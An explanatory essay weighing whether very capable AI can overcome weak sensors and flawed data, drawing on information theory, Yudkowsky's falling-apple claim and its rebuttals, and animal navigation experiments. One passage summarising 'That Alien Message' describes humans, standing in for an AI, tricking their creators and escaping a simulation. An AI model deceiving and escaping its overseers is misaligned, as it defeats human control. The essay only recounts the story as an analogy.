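# Whether very capable AI can make up for weak sensors and imperfect data in the physical world

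## The argument, and what computation can recover from a measurement

An AI system that acts in the physical world, such as one that drives a car or runs a chemistry experiment, learns from recorded examples, called training data, and then relies on live measurements from sensors such as cameras and thermometers. Sensors are usually few and noisy, and training data usually contain mistakes and omissions. Researchers and engineers disagree about how far better reasoning can make up for these problems. Some expect that very capable AI, meaning a system that reasons at least as well as the best human experts across most intellectual work, will manage with the data that exist today. Others expect that such a system will face limits that reasoning cannot remove, and will need better instruments and new experiments, much as human scientists do.

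The answer affects practical decisions. A carmaker that agrees with the optimists can save money by leaving out the laser scanner. Anyone forecasting how soon AI will produce new drugs has to decide whether the AI must wait for cells to grow in a dish.

### The argument and the reply

The optimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Animals and people act well in the physical world on sparse, noisy senses.
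2. What they add to those senses is processing, which they inherited through evolution or learned during their lives.
3. Machines can have more of this processing than any animal has.
4. So better AI will solve physical problems without better data.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Andrej Karpathy, its former head of AI, have made similar arguments about cars that drive by camera. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim about a superintelligence that watches a few frames of video.

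The opposing claim is that processing cannot add information about the world that is in neither the measurements nor the prior. A prior is the set of expectations a person or model has before a new measurement, whether those come from evolution, training data or theory.

Premise 1 is an existence proof, meaning it infers that something is possible because at least one system already does it. This is strong evidence, but only for a narrow conclusion. Human drivers show that driving is possible with human eyes, a neck to turn them and human prior knowledge, at roughly the human accident rate. Step 4 doesn't follow even if all the premises are true, because it covers physical problems in general, including many that no animal has solved, such as predicting what a new molecule does to a liver cell.

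The more careful writers on each side disagree less than the slogans suggest. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, treats capability as skill in using small amounts of sense data to predict which actions will work. He grants that prediction has limits, but adds that this does not mean humans are near them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, stress the limits. Every instrument has finite precision (the best measurement they know of, of the electron's magnetism, runs to nine significant digits), a theory can be trusted only in conditions where someone has tested it, and in chaotic systems small uncertainties grow until forecasts fail. They also accept that many tasks leave ample room to improve on human performance. Each task has an information limit, which is the best accuracy any method could reach from a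 given set of measurements and a given prior. We need to find out where that limit lies for each task and how close present methods come to it.

### Three shortages under one name

"AI will cope with bad data" can mean several things, and the remedies have little in common.

The live sensors may miss something. A camera facing a low sun may record plain white, or a robot's fingertips may have no pressure sensors. Even an excellent model then receives no information about the relevant object. Science News' *Artificial intelligence needs smart senses to be useful* describes a robot that carries a map of a building and scans its surroundings with a laser. The scan rules out Hall A and leaves Halls B and C equally likely. If the two halls look identical to the laser, further analysis of that scan won't change the odds, but rolling forward to the next doorway might settle the matter in seconds.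 Engineers use the term active sensing for moving, touching or otherwise acting to get a more informative measurement.

The training data may instead contain errors. For example, people mislabel photographs, or a badly calibrated thermometer reads high for ten years. Extra computation sometimes works very well on such errors and sometimes does nothing, depending on whether they cancel out.

A gap in the training data, where whole kinds of situation or intervention are absent, is the hardest shortage to notice because every row in the data may be accurate. Imagine a factory whose operators always raise temperature and pressure together, and whose log shows that batches spoil when they do. Nobody can tell from the log alone which of the two spoils the batch. One run with only the pressure raised would help more than another decade of the same log. The log is observational data, a record of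 what happened by itself or in the normal course of work, while the extra run would provide interventional data, a record of what happened after someone deliberately changed something. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue more generally that different mechanisms can fit the same observations equally well, and that picking the true one may take interventions or further assumptions. An AI with a good theory of the chemistry could supply such an assumption, and might then identify the cause from the log.

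Human expertise shows the same dependence. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which livestock judges and weather forecasters perform well while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists do not. Feedback was a large part of Shanteau's explanation. A forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether it rained. It is implausible that livestock judges do better because they are more intelligent.

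Much of the current debate about AI and data concerns gaps of this sort. Reed argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that slow, laborious contact with the real world is the only such source. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data bottlenecks will slow a rapid acceleration of AI progress but not stop it. The two views differ more over how long it takes to get the missing data than over whether those data matter. Neither view is the same as step 4 of the argument, in which better data are unnecessary.

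### Bayes' rule and one alarm

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a measurement should make to a belief. For an obstacle on the road and a sensor that raises an alarm, it reads:

P(obstacle | alarm) = P(alarm | obstacle) × P(obstacle) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose an obstacle has a prior probability of 0.01 on any stretch of road. The sensor flags nine in ten stretches that have an obstacle (a hit rate of 0.9) and one in ten that are clear (a false-alarm rate of 0.1). Out of 10,000 stretches, 100 have an obstacle, and the sensor flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clear stretches. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are therefore for real obstacles, so the probability of an obstacle given an alarm is 0.083. This surprises most people because the sensor is right on nine stretches in ten.

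If a second sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, both will raise alarms on 81 of the 100 blocked stretches and on 99 of the 9,900 clear ones. The probability that a stretch is blocked when both sensors raise an alarm is therefore 81 out of 180, or 0.45. Adding a second mediocre sensor raises a low probability to nearly even odds, without any improvement in the reasoning.

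Suppose instead that the second alarm comes from the next frame of the same camera, and that this frame repeats the first, including any fault such as a smear on the lens. Once the first alarm has sounded, the second will follow whether or not the road is clear, so it adds no information and the probability stays at 0.083. Software that treated the frames as independent would report 0.45 after two frames and near-certainty after ten, although it had only one independent reading.

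A saturated camera is the limiting case. With the sun in the lens, the image is white whether or not there is an obstacle. The two likelihoods are equal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule and the probability of an obstacle stays at the prior of 0.01. No algorithm can tell from this image whether there is an obstacle, but a better one can recognise that the camera is saturated and slow the car down, which improves safety.

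### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Information theory turns this into a general limit. It measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of uncertainty; an obstacle with a prior probability of 0.01 carries only about 0.081 bits, because the answer is nearly always no. Mutual information is the average amount by which a reading R reduces uncertainty about the state of the world W:

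I(W; R) = H(W) − H(W | R)

H(W) is the uncertainty before the reading, and H(W | R) is the average uncertainty left after it. For the sensor above, the mutual information is about 0.025 bits, so one reading removes roughly a third of the uncertainty about the obstacle. Two independent sensors together remove about 0.047 bits. The repeated frame adds no information to the first, and the saturated camera provides none.

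Consider next a chain: the world produces a reading, and a computer turns the reading into an estimate E. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that

I(W; E) ≤ I(W; R)

The estimate holds no more information about the world than the reading does. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* prove this in a few lines. The computer made the estimate from the reading alone, so the estimate adds nothing for someone who already has the reading. The two together therefore hold exactly as much information about the world as the reading by itself, and the estimate alone cannot hold more than the two together. The notes also give a stricter limit for noisy channels. A channel that flips one yes-or-no signal in ten, as the obstacle sensor does, passes on at most 64% of the information its input carried about anything earlier in the chain, however the earlier stages are designed.

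Limiting the bits of information in a measurement also limits how good decisions based on it can be. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) restates the classical result that adding noise to an experiment cannot lower the smallest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve with it. This holds for any decision and any way of counting losses, so the limit does not depend on bits being the right measure.

The inequality requires that the estimate depend on the world only through the reading, a condition that debates about AI often leave out. A car that also uses a map, or a model trained on a million other roads, has a second source of information about the world. The limit then applies to the reading and the stored knowledge together. The opposing claim would therefore be false if it didn't mention the prior.

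### How much room the limit leaves

Xie sums up the inequality on a lecture slide: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." This is true for an ideal reasoner but often false for the methods people use. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) worked out how much such manipulation can help in a simple case.

Their task has two classes, each a cloud of points in 2,000 dimensions, and a classifier must decide which cloud a new point came from. An ideal classifier knows the true centre of each cloud, while a realistic one estimates the centres from labelled examples and picks the nearer. In the noisier of their two main simulated settings, the ideal classifier's error rate is 22.7%, according to their formula. The realistic classifier's error rate is 45% with 100 training examples split evenly between the classes, close to the 50%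 expected from guessing, and 26.0% with 10,000. They then reduce every point to 1,000 dimensions, keeping the direction that separates the classes. The reduced points contain no extra information, but they are easier to learn from, and the error rate falls to 24.5%. This gain shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, and no processing can bring the error rate below 22.7%.

So with the same sensor, the error ranges from 45% down to 22.7% depending on what the classifier has learned. Much of what looks like a sensor problem may come from gaps in that learning. Turgeman and Tirer found something similar with noisy photographs, which an ordinary neural network classified better when the images were cleaned up first. They trained the cleaning program on 15,000 clean pictures from outside the classifier's training set, so some of the improvement could have come from the new data, but a version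 trained without any clean pictures gave similar results.

Codebreaking shows a wider gap between what data contain and what anyone can get out of them. An intercepted message may contain the enemy's whole plan, as measured by mutual information, and still be useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of how much data improve the best prediction an observer can make with a fixed family of methods that the observer is able to run. This measure equals ordinary mutual information if the family is unrestricted. When the family is restricted, computation can increase usable information, as decrypting the message does, without increasing mutual information. If physical data are often like ciphertext, with the answer present but hard to extract, then the optimists are right about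 many problems.

Nottingham, writing as a non-specialist in a blog post, objects that accounts like this leave out where the processing step comes from. It had to be learned, usually from far more data than it is later applied to, and that learning brings in information about the world. Her objection has less force against the cipher that Xu and colleagues use, where the public key already determines the private one and a long enough calculation would find it. It has much more force against learned image features, because a model that reads blurred photographs well has been trained on an enormous collection of pictures, many of them sharp.

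A better prior moves the limit in the same way. The single alarm earlier gave a probability of 0.083. If a better model has learned that the road passes a school at closing time, and that one such stretch in ten has somebody on it, the same alarm from the same sensor gives a probability of 0.5. The extra information comes from earlier observations of school roads, which enter through the prior instead of a second sensor. The gain lasts only while the prior fits. During the school holidays, 0.5 is far too high, and the error can't be detected from the alarm.

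Recent AI results in mathematics do not settle the question, because they needed no sensors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) observes that mathematicians can derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Whether computation can make up for faulty data depends heavily on the kind of fault. Random noise varies from reading to reading, so averaging independent readings reduces it. Systematic error shifts the readings in the same direction, so more data of the same kind does not remove it.

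If an instrument has random noise of 10 units and a systematic error of 1 unit, averaging n independent readings divides the random error by the square root of n but leaves the systematic error unchanged. After 100 readings, the random error is also 1 unit, and the typical total error is about 1.4 units. After a million readings, the random error is 0.01 units, and the total is 1 unit to three decimal places. The last 999,900 readings reduced the total error by about 0.4 units, and another billion would barely reduce it further.

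A large dataset removes the noise, even though the noise starts out ten times larger than the extra unit. It does not remove the extra unit, so the prediction that "the model will learn to see through the noise" can be sound for one dataset and hopeless for another. A model trained on a million readings from this instrument will learn to reproduce the extra unit accurately, and tests on further readings from the same instrument will not expose the mistake because they contain it too.

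A capable model can sometimes work out an instrument's offset from its log. If a thermometer's log includes readings taken in melting ice, a model that knows the melting point of ice can calculate the offset and correct every other entry. The data and the model's prior knowledge together contain the information needed. Without some such reference point, a reading of 21 fits a true value of 20 with an offset of 1 exactly as well as a true value of 21 with no offset. As with the saturated camera, the likelihoods are equal, so somebody has to check the instrument against a known standard or a second instrument with different faults.

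A designer can also look for a solution in which the missing unit does not matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in an interview for Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He argued that a less able designer picks a molecular structure that works only if certain parameters are just right, and then has to measure them. A smarter one searches a huge space of designs for a structure that will work anyway, the way a Lego brick clicks into place without anyone measuring it. In the example, a shaft with 3 units of clearance will turn in its hole despite the systematic error, while one with half a unit may jam.

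This seems to be the optimists' best reply to the data-processing inequality, because it accepts the theorem entirely. But it works only if the designer knows that the error is nearer 1 unit than 5, and if a design that tolerates the error exists. The essay's author is unpersuaded, and points out that chess gives a player perfect information while most practical problems do not. He cites Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament. That number shows how Edison worked, but it is little evidence of the minimum number of trials needed. A modern chemist would need far fewer, because textbooks now contain a century of other people's measurements.

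## Inferring physics from three frames of a falling apple

The most extreme estimate of how few observations a good reasoner needs comes from Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that includes an argument. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 by today's scale, and stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256. One star changes each second, timed so that the sequence looks regular only from Earth. People treat each change as a bit, and they have 4,194,304 bits when the changes stop after about a month and a half.

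The bits form a grid, 512 cells wide and 256 high, with 32 bits in each cell. Scientists work on it for years and narrow the explanations to two theories. One is that the grid shows a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves cell by cell under simple rules. Ten years after the first grid, a second one starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton theory. The scientists have to make major revisions to the five-dimensional physics after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who are running the Earth as a simulation, and the humans eventually escape by tricking them. In this story, the humans represent an AI and the senders represent the people who built it.

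Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He then claims, in a passage people still argue about, that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame, he writes, if it also saw a bent blade of grass. In his account, general relativity would perhaps rank below Newton's mechanics but would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". Readers have since retold this as the stronger claim that the machine would deduce the laws of physics.

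### What a bit of evidence can do

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data limits what can be inferred. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit with no correlation to some quantity carries no information about it. Repeated halving still narrows the possibilities quickly, so twenty ideal yes-or-no answers can single out one hypothesis among a million equally likely ones, and thirty can single out one among a billion. He objects that people hear "there is a limit" and assume it is near human performance.

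Hypotheses don't start out equally likely, though. The ideal he appeals to is Solomonoff induction, which gives a starting weight to every computer program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and any program whose output conflicts with the data is eliminated. No real computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs to run. The ideal is still useful because it shows how much evidence a more complex theory needs to make up for its lower starting weight. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and needs ten bits of evidence in its favour to catch up.

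The bits in a webcam frame help to choose between two theories of gravity only where the theories predict different pixels. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits, while one reader who took Yudkowsky's side guessed that general relativity fits in less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. But nearly all the bits in the frame describe the scuffs on the apple, the leaves behind it and sensor noise.

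### The apple in numbers

It is easy to work out how much three frames reveal about the fall. Call the apple's heights in successive frames x₁, x₂ and x₃. If the apple moved at a steady speed, the two gaps between them would be equal. The difference between the gaps, called the second difference, therefore measures acceleration. At 30 frames a second its size is

|x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁| = g × Δt² = 9.81 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres

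or about 1.1 centimetres. Suppose each pixel covers 1 millimetre, so that each height may be wrong by up to half a millimetre. The middle height counts twice, so in the worst case the errors add up to 2 millimetres, or about 18% of the answer. The camera has placed the acceleration somewhere between 8.0 and 11.6 metres per second squared.

Even this assumes that the observer knows the scale. An apple twice as large, twice as far away and accelerating twice as fast would produce the same three pictures. Without a known length and a known frame rate, the observer can only express the acceleration as about eleven pixels per frame per frame. Three frames also cannot show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration will fit any three heights, so testing this requires at least a fourth frame.

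Using the first, ninth and seventeenth frames of a longer clip, during which an apple dropped from rest falls about 1.4 metres, cuts the worst-case error to 0.3%. But relativistic corrections to gravity at the Earth's surface are of order one part in a billion. (The relevant ratio, GM/rc², is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light.) Over three frames, this correction shifts the apple by less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom, and the pixel is over a hundred million times too coarse to show it. Even a perfect camera could not use this shift to distinguish relativity from Newton's law, because a planet with very slightly more mass would produce the same shift under Newton's law.

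### Which laws fit the frames

The fullest reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It disputes the claim that the frames would make Newton's gravity a leading theory and general relativity fairly probable, which is a stronger claim than the one in the story. On the weaker reading, the machine only writes the equations down, which titotal considers little achievement because a monkey at a typewriter could do the same.

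According to the reply, the pictures do contain a good deal of information. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its middle shift further than marks near its edge, some marks vanish on one side, and new ones appear on the other. A solid object rotating in three dimensions explains all of this neatly. A third frame shows that motion can speed up. After that, additional frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 shows very little that the first 2,000 did not.

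titotal then points out that, taken at face value, falling apples are evidence against Newton. His law makes every mass attract every other, yet two apples dropped side by side do not visibly approach each other. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is under three trillionths of a newton. Left alone for ten seconds, each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's own figure is roughly a tenth of this, because the calculation forgets to divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the laboratory, he needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the draughts.

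Meanwhile, plenty of other laws fit the frames:

- the ground pulls on everything with a constant force;
- the camera and the apple are inside an accelerating spaceship;
- objects respond to some unseen property that resembles electric charge;
- things simply speed up downwards unless something stops them.

Newton's theory can explain the same frames only by assuming an object outside them about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The frames also can't show how gravity depends on distance, because over a one-metre fall the pull grows by only three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law. A reasoner who prefers short explanations would therefore choose a constant downward acceleration rather than Newton's theory, let alone Einstein's.

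Titotal thinks the grass doesn't help either, because the bend of a blade depends on its weight and stiffness, and the stiffness comes from plant cells too small for a webcam to see. Titotal also invites readers to study a picture of an apple and another of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Anyone who inferred general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

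### What readers answered

Some readers objected to the assumption that Newton's law is simpler than general relativity. For a mind already familiar with curved geometry, they argued, general relativity might take no more bits to state. One reader, who declined to defend the three-frame claim itself, thought titotal had confused laws that are short to write with laws that take little computation to simulate. titotal replied that Einstein's theory does look natural to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, but that three frames of an apple don't provide that knowledge.

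Whichever theory this argument favors, the webcam's frames add no evidence for it. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to state than Newton's law, it starts with about a millionth of the weight, and if it takes 20 fewer, it starts with about a million times the weight. Both theories predict the same pixels, so their likelihoods are equal and, as with the saturated camera earlier, the prior ratio stays the same after three frames or three thousand.

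The better answers rely mostly on details other than the fall itself. Readers of *That Alien Message* listed what a video of a falling rock might reveal: the density of the air from its drag, the composition of the rock from its appearance, the design of the camera from its lens flares, and the nature of the lamp or sun from its light. Others suggested using the light to work out electromagnetism and then relativity, which is closer to Einstein's route. Water droplets bend light, and a cheap lens leaves coloured fringes because it bends each colour differently. These are real clues, and an analysis that tracks only the apple's height ignores them.

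These effects are also faint. Drag on an apple that has just left the branch is less than a thousandth of its weight by the third frame, while the measurement uncertainty is 18%. An ordinary camera reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a white apple under red light can look the same as a red apple under white light. This also mostly removes spectral lines, the narrow bright or dark bands that helped physicists work out the structure of atoms. A webcam with a prism in front of it would be a far better physics instrument, but adding the prism changes the sensor.

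One reader raised a problem that affects both sides. A law of gravity doesn't predict pixels by itself. The full hypothesis must also describe a planet, an apple, a lamp and a camera, plus the rules that turn them into a grid of numbers, and this description may be far longer than the law. Solomonoff induction counts the total length, so it might prefer a clumsier law that needs a shorter description of the scene. Another reader thought the description might fit in a megabyte, in which case a few frames could contain enough data to justify it, but nobody has done the calculation.

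### A message that people did decode

The dispute led to an informal experiment. *Contest an alien message* (2022) gave readers of the forum LessWrong an unexplained binary file and about two weeks to find the process that produced it. The stated aim was to see whether reasoners with limited computing power could do what Solomonoff induction does in principle.

Readers needed two days to work out how the file was generated. Several recognised it as a list of 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format, then noticed that some numbers were exactly half of earlier ones. The generating rule works through the list from the start. If either of the next two numbers, x and y, has an absolute value greater than 2, it appends x/2 to the end of the list. Otherwise it appends xy + 1, x − y and y − x. One reader's program of about a dozen lines reproduced the file exactly.

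In *Alien message contest solution* (2022), the organiser counts this as evidence for the power of intelligence, but also calls the puzzle a little too easy. The file contained the system's entire history, whereas a real observer gets a few measurements of something much larger. The numbers were also accurate to about sixteen digits, and nearly every one provided another test of the rule. By contrast, the three frames of the apple yield a single acceleration, accurate to about one digit.

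A follow-up, *Challenge a much more alien message*, again asked readers to find the short program behind a file. Its author expected nobody to succeed, and meant partly to show how hard it is for people to recover even fairly simple programs. Finding a short program can take a great deal of computation. There are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a physical machine could not try them all and would need good ideas about where to look, which a superintelligence might have. Codebreaking has the same gap between available and usable information, and extra intelligence helps most with this kind of gap.

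### Listing a theory and choosing it

Read literally, Yudkowsky's claim may well be true. A machine that had explored enough mathematics would know about curved geometries, as Bernhard Riemann did decades before Einstein needed them, and it could put general relativity on a list of possible laws. But it could do this without seeing any of the frames. They show only that things accelerate, which hardly narrows the list, and every other law that predicts the same pixels remains on it.

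Choosing from the list takes a measurement for which the theories predict different results. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ on how much starlight bends as it passes the edge of the Sun. General relativity predicts 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, and the usual Newtonian calculation gives half of that. Astronomers could check this with photographs taken during a solar eclipse, while a million videos of apples would not have settled the question. A machine that already had both theories could have worked out which photograph to take, and might have saved physicists decades. In the story, too, years of work by a planet of geniuses leave two possible theories, and it takes 128 new bits to eliminate one of them.

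titotal accepts that no real AI would be as starved of data as the one in the thought experiment. Such a system could read general relativity in a textbook. But laws of physics are an unusually favourable case for clever inference, because they are short and hold everywhere, so that evidence from anywhere bears on them. The facts that an engineer needs are often long and local. Someone who knows every relevant law still can't say exactly how a particular lump of silicon will conduct electricity without knowing its temperature and which impurities are in it.

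## How animals and people act on sparse senses

Biologists can alter an animal's senses and measure how its behaviour changes, which nobody can do with the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's story. These experiments are the best evidence for the optimists' first premise, that animals act well on sparse, noisy senses. They also show what else each animal needs to act well.

### Desert ants and the length of a stride

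Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* scavenge on North African salt pans that have few landmarks. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports that they make trips of up to 1,200 metres, then walk straight back to a nest entrance they often can't see until they are very close.

The ant does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of the stretches it has walked. If stretch i has length dᵢ and compass angle θᵢ, the ant's position relative to the nest is

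x = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ and y = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ

and the way home is the same vector reversed. An ant that has walked 30 metres east and 40 metres north is 50 metres from home, however much it wandered in between. It gets the angles from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which people can hardly see at all.

To find out how ants measure distance, biologists in Tunisia trained them to walk 10 metres along a straight channel from their nest to a feeder. They caught the ants at the feeder, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others short. Each ant then walked home along a parallel channel, and the biologists noted where it turned round and began to search for the nest. In groups of 25, ants with normal legs typically began searching at 10.2 metres, ants on stilts at 15.3 metres and ants with shortened legs at 5.75 metres. These distances fit what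 we would expect if an ant keeps some tally of its strides and walks the same number home.

The sizes of the errors fit less well. High-speed film showed that stilts lengthened the stride by about 14% and cutting the legs shortened it by 33%. An equal number of strides should therefore have taken the ants about 11.6 metres on stilts and 6.8 metres on cut legs. The biologists could raise the prediction for stilts to 14.25 metres by assuming a faster walk with longer strides, but the ants on stilts had walked slightly slower than normal.

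The biologists returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder. The ants on stilts now searched at 10.55 metres and those with shortened legs at 10.25 metres. They had measured both directions with the same abnormal stride, so the error cancelled out, and they didn't need to know their stride length in metres. This is a natural example of the kind of solution Bostrom had in mind, where a systematic error does no harm because the design doesn't depend on it. It worked only while the error stayed the same, and an ant whose legs changed at the feeder could not detect the change from its step count.

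The ants use more than a count of their strides. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* notes that they still get home accurately when part of the route runs over hills, which lengthens the walk without moving the nest any further away. According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, they have a second distance gauge, based on how the image of the ground moves across their eyes.

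### Honeybees and the striped tunnel

A flying bee takes no steps, so it must measure distance another way. Biologists can read its estimate from the waggle dance, which a forager performs in the hive after finding food and which other bees use to find that food. The angle of the dance gives the direction relative to the sun. The length of the waggle grows roughly in proportion to the distance, for distances from under 100 metres to over a kilometre, according to *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* (Egelhaaf and Lindemann, 2025).

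Biologists once thought that bees judged distance by the energy they used. The rival theory was that they added up optic flow, the movement of the surroundings across the eye. For a bee flying at speed v past a surface at a distance D to its side, the image moves at an angular speed of

ω = v ÷ D

If a bee stays a constant distance D from its surroundings, the total image motion over a flight is the distance flown divided by D. The bee therefore measures a ratio, much as the webcam in the apple example measured acceleration only in pixels. Flying 10 metres past a hedge 1 metre away produces the same total image motion as flying 100 metres past a wood 10 metres away.

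Srinivasan, Zhang and colleagues (2000), in *Honeybee Navigation*, used this ambiguity to test the two theories. They had bees reach food through a short, narrow tunnel, a flight that takes little energy but produces a lot of image motion. The Australian National University's *How do honeybees calibrate their odometer?* says that bees that had flown through patterned tunnels 6 metres long signalled a distance of 200 metres. An error of this size is plausible, because a wall 6 centimetres away produces over 30 times as much image motion per metre as a hedge 2 metres away. As a control, the researchers lined a tunnel with horizontal stripes, which produce almost no image motion for a bee flying along them. Biology Pages' *Honeybee Communication* reports that these bees performed the round dance, which signals food close to the hive. The energy theory cannot explain the difference, since only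 the pattern on the walls had changed.

The error also spreads to other bees. In a later experiment that Biology Pages describes, foragers fed in a striped tunnel 11 metres away danced as though the food were 70 metres away. Most of the bees they recruited flew past the tunnel and searched at 70 metres.

Si, Srinivasan and Zhang found in *Honeybee navigation* that changing the contrast and fineness of the pattern made little difference to the distance bees signalled, and that even faint patterns produced a strong signal. But changes in the bees' clearance from nearby surfaces cause a systematic error in their gauge. *Honeybee Odometry* reports that, outdoors, bees flying close to the ground signal a much larger distance than bees flying the same route higher up.

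Bees that know the area are much harder to fool. Egelhaaf and Lindemann describe experiments in which bees could see the surrounding landscape above the tunnel. Bees new to the area relied on the image motion in the tunnel, while bees familiar with the landscape didn't. This supports the optimists to some extent, because knowledge from earlier flights corrected a misleading measurement. The correction worked because the bees had made those flights and could still see the landmarks.

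*Oscillations make a self-scaled model for honeybees' visual odometer reliable* proposes another way to resolve the ambiguity, in which a bee gets the missing scale from its own oscillations in flight. This would be active sensing, but the proposal is a mathematical model, not an observation of what bees do. According to ANU, Srinivasan's group has already used the simpler principle to write algorithms that fly a helicopter without a pilot.

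### Jumping spiders and useful blur

A jumping spider has to know how far away a fly is before it pounces, and it can judge this with a single eye by using blur. A lens focuses near and far objects at different depths behind it, and the retina of the spider's main eyes has several layers, so an object that is sharp on one layer is blurred on another. A blurred image alone could show either a sharp object out of focus or a fuzzy object in focus. Comparing it with a second image at a different focus resolves the ambiguity, and the difference in blur gives the distance.

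*A Note on the Depth-from-Defocus Mechanism of Jumping Spiders* tested how well this could work by building a three-dimensional computer model of the main eye of one species, *Metaphidippus aeneolus*. The researchers generated the images that the spider would see and ran a standard algorithm for estimating distance from blur. The algorithm did best on images averaged over the full thickness of the receptor layers. A thick receptor layer looks like a defect, since it smears the image, but it may help the spider to judge distance. (This was a simulation, so it doesn't show what the spider's brain does with the images.)

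The spider manages this with very little computation. *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception* points out that vertebrates evolved massive neural networks to interpret visual scenes, while spiders and insects face similar tasks without room for a large brain. The optics of the spider's eyes handle much of the task. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2019) copied the idea in *Compact single-shot metalens depth sensors inspired by eyes of jumping spiders*, using an ultrathin engineered lens to measure depth from a single exposure with little computation. This counts against the optimists' second premise, that processing is what animals add to their senses, because here an unusual sensor reduces the need for processing.

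The spider also moves its eyes to collect better information. Its main eyes are sharp but have a narrow field of view. Its other eyes cover a wide field in less detail. *A Comparative Analysis of the Camera-like Eyes of Jumping Spiders and Humans* puts the resolution of the front pair of these wide-field eyes at 0.3 cycles per degree in *M. aeneolus*. At that resolution, black and white stripes would blur into grey if each pair of stripes were narrower than about six full moons side by side. According to *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, the wide-field eyes detect movement, the spider turns towards it, and the sharp eyes then scan the object and follow it if it moves. The spider stalks its prey and pounces only after this scan. A camera fixed to a wall, with the same vision as the wide-field eyes, would detect the fly but could not identify it.

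### How much the human eye takes in

Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, as a reader can confirm by staring at one letter on this page and counting the legible letters on each side. People feel that they see the whole scene in detail because they find detail wherever they look. Memory and expectation fill in the parts they aren't looking at. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene around them to show how little they took in.

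Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information enters the eye and how much of it people use. A cone, one of the light-sensitive cells for daytime vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million or so cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. To estimate the output, they take a typist who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded takes in one of 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. The rates in their table run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to about 50 for recognising objects. The input is around a hundred million times the output.

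The output figure depends on what counts as output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts which key a typist presses but not how hard, because pressing slightly harder doesn't change the text. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but objects that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Even if the true rate were a thousand times the estimate, the eye would still take in about a hundred thousand times more information than the person uses.

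On these figures, calling human senses sparse is misleading, but the eye's output is much smaller than its input. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, at 100 million bits per second or less. *The restless brain* puts it at about a million, and says that only about 10,000 bits per second reach the layer of the visual cortex where the signals arrive. It concludes that the brain has to interpret and predict events from "seemingly impoverished data". The webcam from the apple example produces about 220 million raw bits per second at 30 frames a second, which is more than either estimate for the optic nerve, though many of the webcam's bits are redundant.

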